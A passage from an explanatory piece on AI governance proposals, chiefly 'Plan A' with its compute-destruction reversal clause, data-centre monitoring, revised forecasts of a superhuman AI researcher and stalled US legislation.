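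The plan includes a way to reverse the deal if it fails. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the deal began. This would leave both countries roughly where they started and remove some of the temptation to sign, build up and then defect. It would also be extraordinarily expensive. By then hospitals and banks might depend on those chips, so each government would be threatening to wreck much of the other's economy. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the strategy and would like rival plans written out in the same detail. That would be useful, since flaws are easier to find in a plan with specific years and percentages than in a call for international cooperation.

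Neither proposal is close to adoption. VandeHei and Allen write that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised legislation, but one professor of public affairs told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

Time is a bigger problem for Plan A, which puts its deal in 2029. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. In November, four months after publishing the plan, its authors moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Lifland now wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments negotiate. If the new forecast is right, engineers would have to start on the monitoring equipment now, well before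 either government had agreed to use it.
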